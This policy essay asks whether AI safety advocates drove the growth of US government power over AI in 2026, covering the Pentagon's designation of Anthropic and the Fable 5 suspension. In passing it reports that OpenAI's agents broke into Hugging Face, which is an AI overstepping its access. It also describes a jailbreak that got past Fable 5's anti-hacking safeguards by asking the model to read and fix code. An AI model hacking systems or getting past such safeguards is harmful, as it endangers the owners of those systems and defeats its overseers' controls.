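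Even to keep covering equally capable models, SB 53 will need new decisions about its computing-power threshold. The Reason Foundation says algorithms often become twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match the abilities of a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing power after four years, and so fall outside the law. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the threshold already misses recent models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Lowering the threshold would bring more developers under the law, which Chilson could count as the expansion he predicted. Supporters could reply that the change only kept the law applying to the same level of danger.

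## Whether safety advocates caused the growth of state power over AI

The harshest measures against an American AI company in 2026 came from the Trump administration, not from the state legislatures that opponents of SB 53 were watching for heavier rules. In March, the Pentagon barred its contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the department. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Critics had predicted that AI safety advocates would expand government power, and the government did take more power over AI that year. Whether the advocates caused this depends on who wanted each measure, and why.

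### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in March 2025, and that September it insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

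In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 4 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified the company that he had designated it a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the government had never before applied this label to an American company.

Libertarians would have had little reason to object if the Pentagon had only ended its contract, since any customer may stop buying a product. But the designation also restricts what contractors may use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the government's sanctions unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public refusal. It said they would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars if a court had not blocked them.

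Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California struck one down because the Pentagon had punished the company for its speech. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

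This interpretation gives the Pentagon a lot of power. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivering it. The judges thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of most software suppliers. The technology trade association CCIA called the result "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

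Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

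The Pentagon justified all of this on the grounds that a company's safety restrictions might hinder the military, not that AI was dangerous. A critic could still say that safety advocacy caused the dispute, since a company without such restrictions would have had nothing to refuse. But then the government would have gained AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons without opposition, which would also have increased its power.

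### The suspension of Fable 5

The June order is better evidence for the critics. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos models were too good at hacking to release to the public, and had given access only to selected organisations. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that were supposed to block hacking requests.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without a licence. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order covered immigrants and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no immediate way to exclude only foreigners, so it switched off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, calls this the first time the American government explicitly limited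 the release of a frontier model.

The immediate cause was a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. Nolan's sources close to Amazon say the subject came up on a call about something else. Politico reported, as retold in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about every company's frontier models.

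Some officials already wanted to act before Amazon's warning. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it. Anthropic took days to name them, and one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency pushed for export controls, while others in the administration urged caution. This account comes from two anonymous White House officials. A person close to Anthropic disputed part of it, saying the company had not withheld the name of a partner and that nobody threatened export controls until 12 June.

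The government's stated reasons are less clear. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China or Russia would use the models. A Bloomberg report, in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, says he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts could be right if he named a danger without giving evidence for it. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* says nobody had explained the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion.

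Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. According to the company, this had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. But a White House official said the National Security Agency thought the evidence pointed to a serious vulnerability.

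The administration and Anthropic also disagreed about the negotiations. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that one official said the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate, and another blamed the company's "recklessness". Someone familiar with the company's position said Anthropic had received only a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

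The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic had added safeguards that pass some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. The government's involvement continued. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to give officials a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July.

None of these accounts describes a safety group asking for the order. But Anthropic had made the order easier to justify by saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. One official complained that Anthropic had expanded the customer list "too far and wide", so officials were in effect enforcing Anthropic's own rule more strictly than Anthropic did.

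### How libertarians and others reacted

The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. In *Regulation for Thee, Not for Me*, he recalled that the company had asked for stricter controls more loudly than anyone and had often compared AI to nuclear weapons. A post on the effective altruists' forum, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, sympathised with the company but agreed that it had invited scrutiny by talking so openly about Mythos's hacking abilities.

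The R Street Institute blamed the government. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models. R Street called the Fable directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, also called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, but it agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. R Street called preclearance "a bad idea applied badly", so a fairer procedure would address only part of its objection.

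Anthropic wants the power to block releases to come from a statute with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But Lutnick also acted under a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Specialists interviewed by Reuters doubted that the act covers AI models that people use over the internet. If officials can stretch one law this far, they may stretch the next one too. A new law would protect companies better only if it required officials to show their evidence and let a judge review a decision within days. Anthropic waited about five months for its victory over the Pentagon in California, and that is far too long for a company to have its main product offline.

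Dean Ball opposed both sides. In *American Government Takes Down Claude*, Zvi's collection of reactions, he thought the president probably had the authority to issue the order. He also noted that by excluding Anthropic's foreign staff from its best models, the government might have accidentally created the first regulation of AI's role in improving itself. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), he said that a government willing to remove America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from foreign users had abandoned its own plan to export American AI.

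Ball explained his general position in *2023*, a 2026 essay named after the year he formed his views on AI. He describes techno-optimism as a duty to the ancestors who built tools for us. He expects AI to match and probably exceed most earlier general-purpose technologies in importance, but he rejects comparisons to a new species or a nuclear bomb. His main complaint about "doomers" is that they assume a superintelligence could do almost anything, simply because it is superintelligent, and then treat a ban as the obvious conclusion. He also says he has drawn "a firm line in the sand" against some of the government's actions towards the AI industry, which confirmed fears he already had in 2023.

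His position is consistent, since someone who doubts that AI is an overwhelming danger has less reason to accept emergency powers over it. David Sacks took a different position. He had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture but defended the Fable order, saying the administration had issued it "reluctantly". *Reason* had already sided with Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though not on regulation. Its article on the June order, *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (Brown, 2026), reported Anthropic's complaint that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern.

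The events of June also support 404 Media's argument that accelerationists had backed a president who slowed AI down. The Trump administration took a frontier model off the market, which no safety law in California, New York or Illinois lets an official do. But the suspension lasted less than three weeks, and Trump continued to oppose a general slowdown.

### The calls for pacing and Trump's response

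Safety advocates and AI companies asked for different measures that summer and autumn. The July letter from AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for tools that could slow automated AI development. On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries.

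These proposals would increase state power by different amounts. A company can invite evaluators without any new law, and Anthropic promised to do so on its own. Coordination among competitors would probably need an exemption from antitrust law, which would reduce one government power but give officials some influence over the terms. The mandatory rules OpenAI proposed would need a regulator to enforce them, and a worldwide slowdown might need inspectors in other countries' datacentres.

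Accelerationists and libertarians mostly replied to the proposals as if they were a single proposal. Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves if they meant it. Trump argued that a slowdown could hand Chinese companies an advantage, and that federal law enforcement could already deal with people who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) dismissed much of the talk of rogue AI as science-fiction anxiety, a weak reply after two companies had confirmed that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, made a better objection, warning that if governments review models before release, regulatory capture could let only a few through. Rao's accelerationist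 case for pacing was an exception to this hostility.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls and an external auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so it added little to the state's legal power. The auditors resemble Amodei's evaluators, and his essay may have influenced the accord, although both ideas had been around for years.

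Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had attacked Anthropic's restrictions. The group will review how companies report breaches, jailbreaks and other failures to the government, and suggest stronger responses under existing powers. It also has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend the federal government's role in overseeing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

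Clayton's reason for the new group was almost the opposite of Amodei's. He said "the risk of not being first is high" and that leading the race would help Americans deal with the other risks. This resembles Landau-Taylor's prediction that officials who came to believe in the power of AI would race to control it. But Clayton's group also has to respond to failures, so its purpose is not only to speed up AI.

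### Three explanations

The order of events rules out one simple explanation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, after both of the year's harshest measures.

| Measure | Who wanted it | Main reason given | Could the July attack have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, March | The Pentagon and Trump | Anthropic's restrictions might obstruct military work | No |
| Fable 5 order, June | Security agencies, by one official's account | Hackers or foreign militaries might use the models | No |
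| White House Accord, September | Trump, with six companies agreeing | Companies have responsibilities to the public | Partly |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Trump | America must lead, and must handle AI failures | Partly |

Incidents explain the autumn measures better. The new group's review of how companies report breaches addresses a problem the July attack exposed, and according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times, such incidents had strengthened public fears and put pressure on lawmakers. But both measures were mild compared with those of March and June.

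If safety warnings were the main cause, the government would probably have cited them as its reason and treated similar models alike. The Pentagon's reason had nothing to do with such warnings. The Commerce Department's did overlap with them, since Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands. But officials acted only against Anthropic, even though Jassy had warned them about all frontier models, and one official said they had no intention of moving against other companies. Transformer suspected that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. The California judge's finding of retaliation makes that suspicion more believable, though it concerned the Pentagon's conduct and not the June order. Anthropic's handling of its customer list may also explain the different treatment.

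National security best explains the two harshest measures. The Pentagon wanted AI without a supplier's restrictions, and intelligence officials wanted to keep a hacking tool from foreign rivals. Both aims are old. Licence rules for encryption exports, for instance, came long before any AI safety movement had influence in Washington. The government would probably have learned about Fable's abilities even without Anthropic's public warnings, because the company says it spent weeks testing the safeguards with American officials before the launch.

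The warnings may still have affected the timing. Anthropic's publicity made companies around the world eager to get Mythos, which lengthened its customer list and made officials more nervous. A quieter company might have had a few more months before the security agencies became interested. That effect is much smaller than the one critics predicted, and silence would have left hospitals and banks less time to repair their software.

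Safety advocates are more clearly responsible for the state transparency laws, since they campaigned for them openly. Those laws also expanded government, but through published rules and fines that companies can challenge in court. Safety advocates would also be much more responsible for federal power if Congress passed the mandatory rules that OpenAI requested or the blocking power that Anthropic wanted. Anthropic still wanted that power in July, a few weeks after the government had used a similar one against it.
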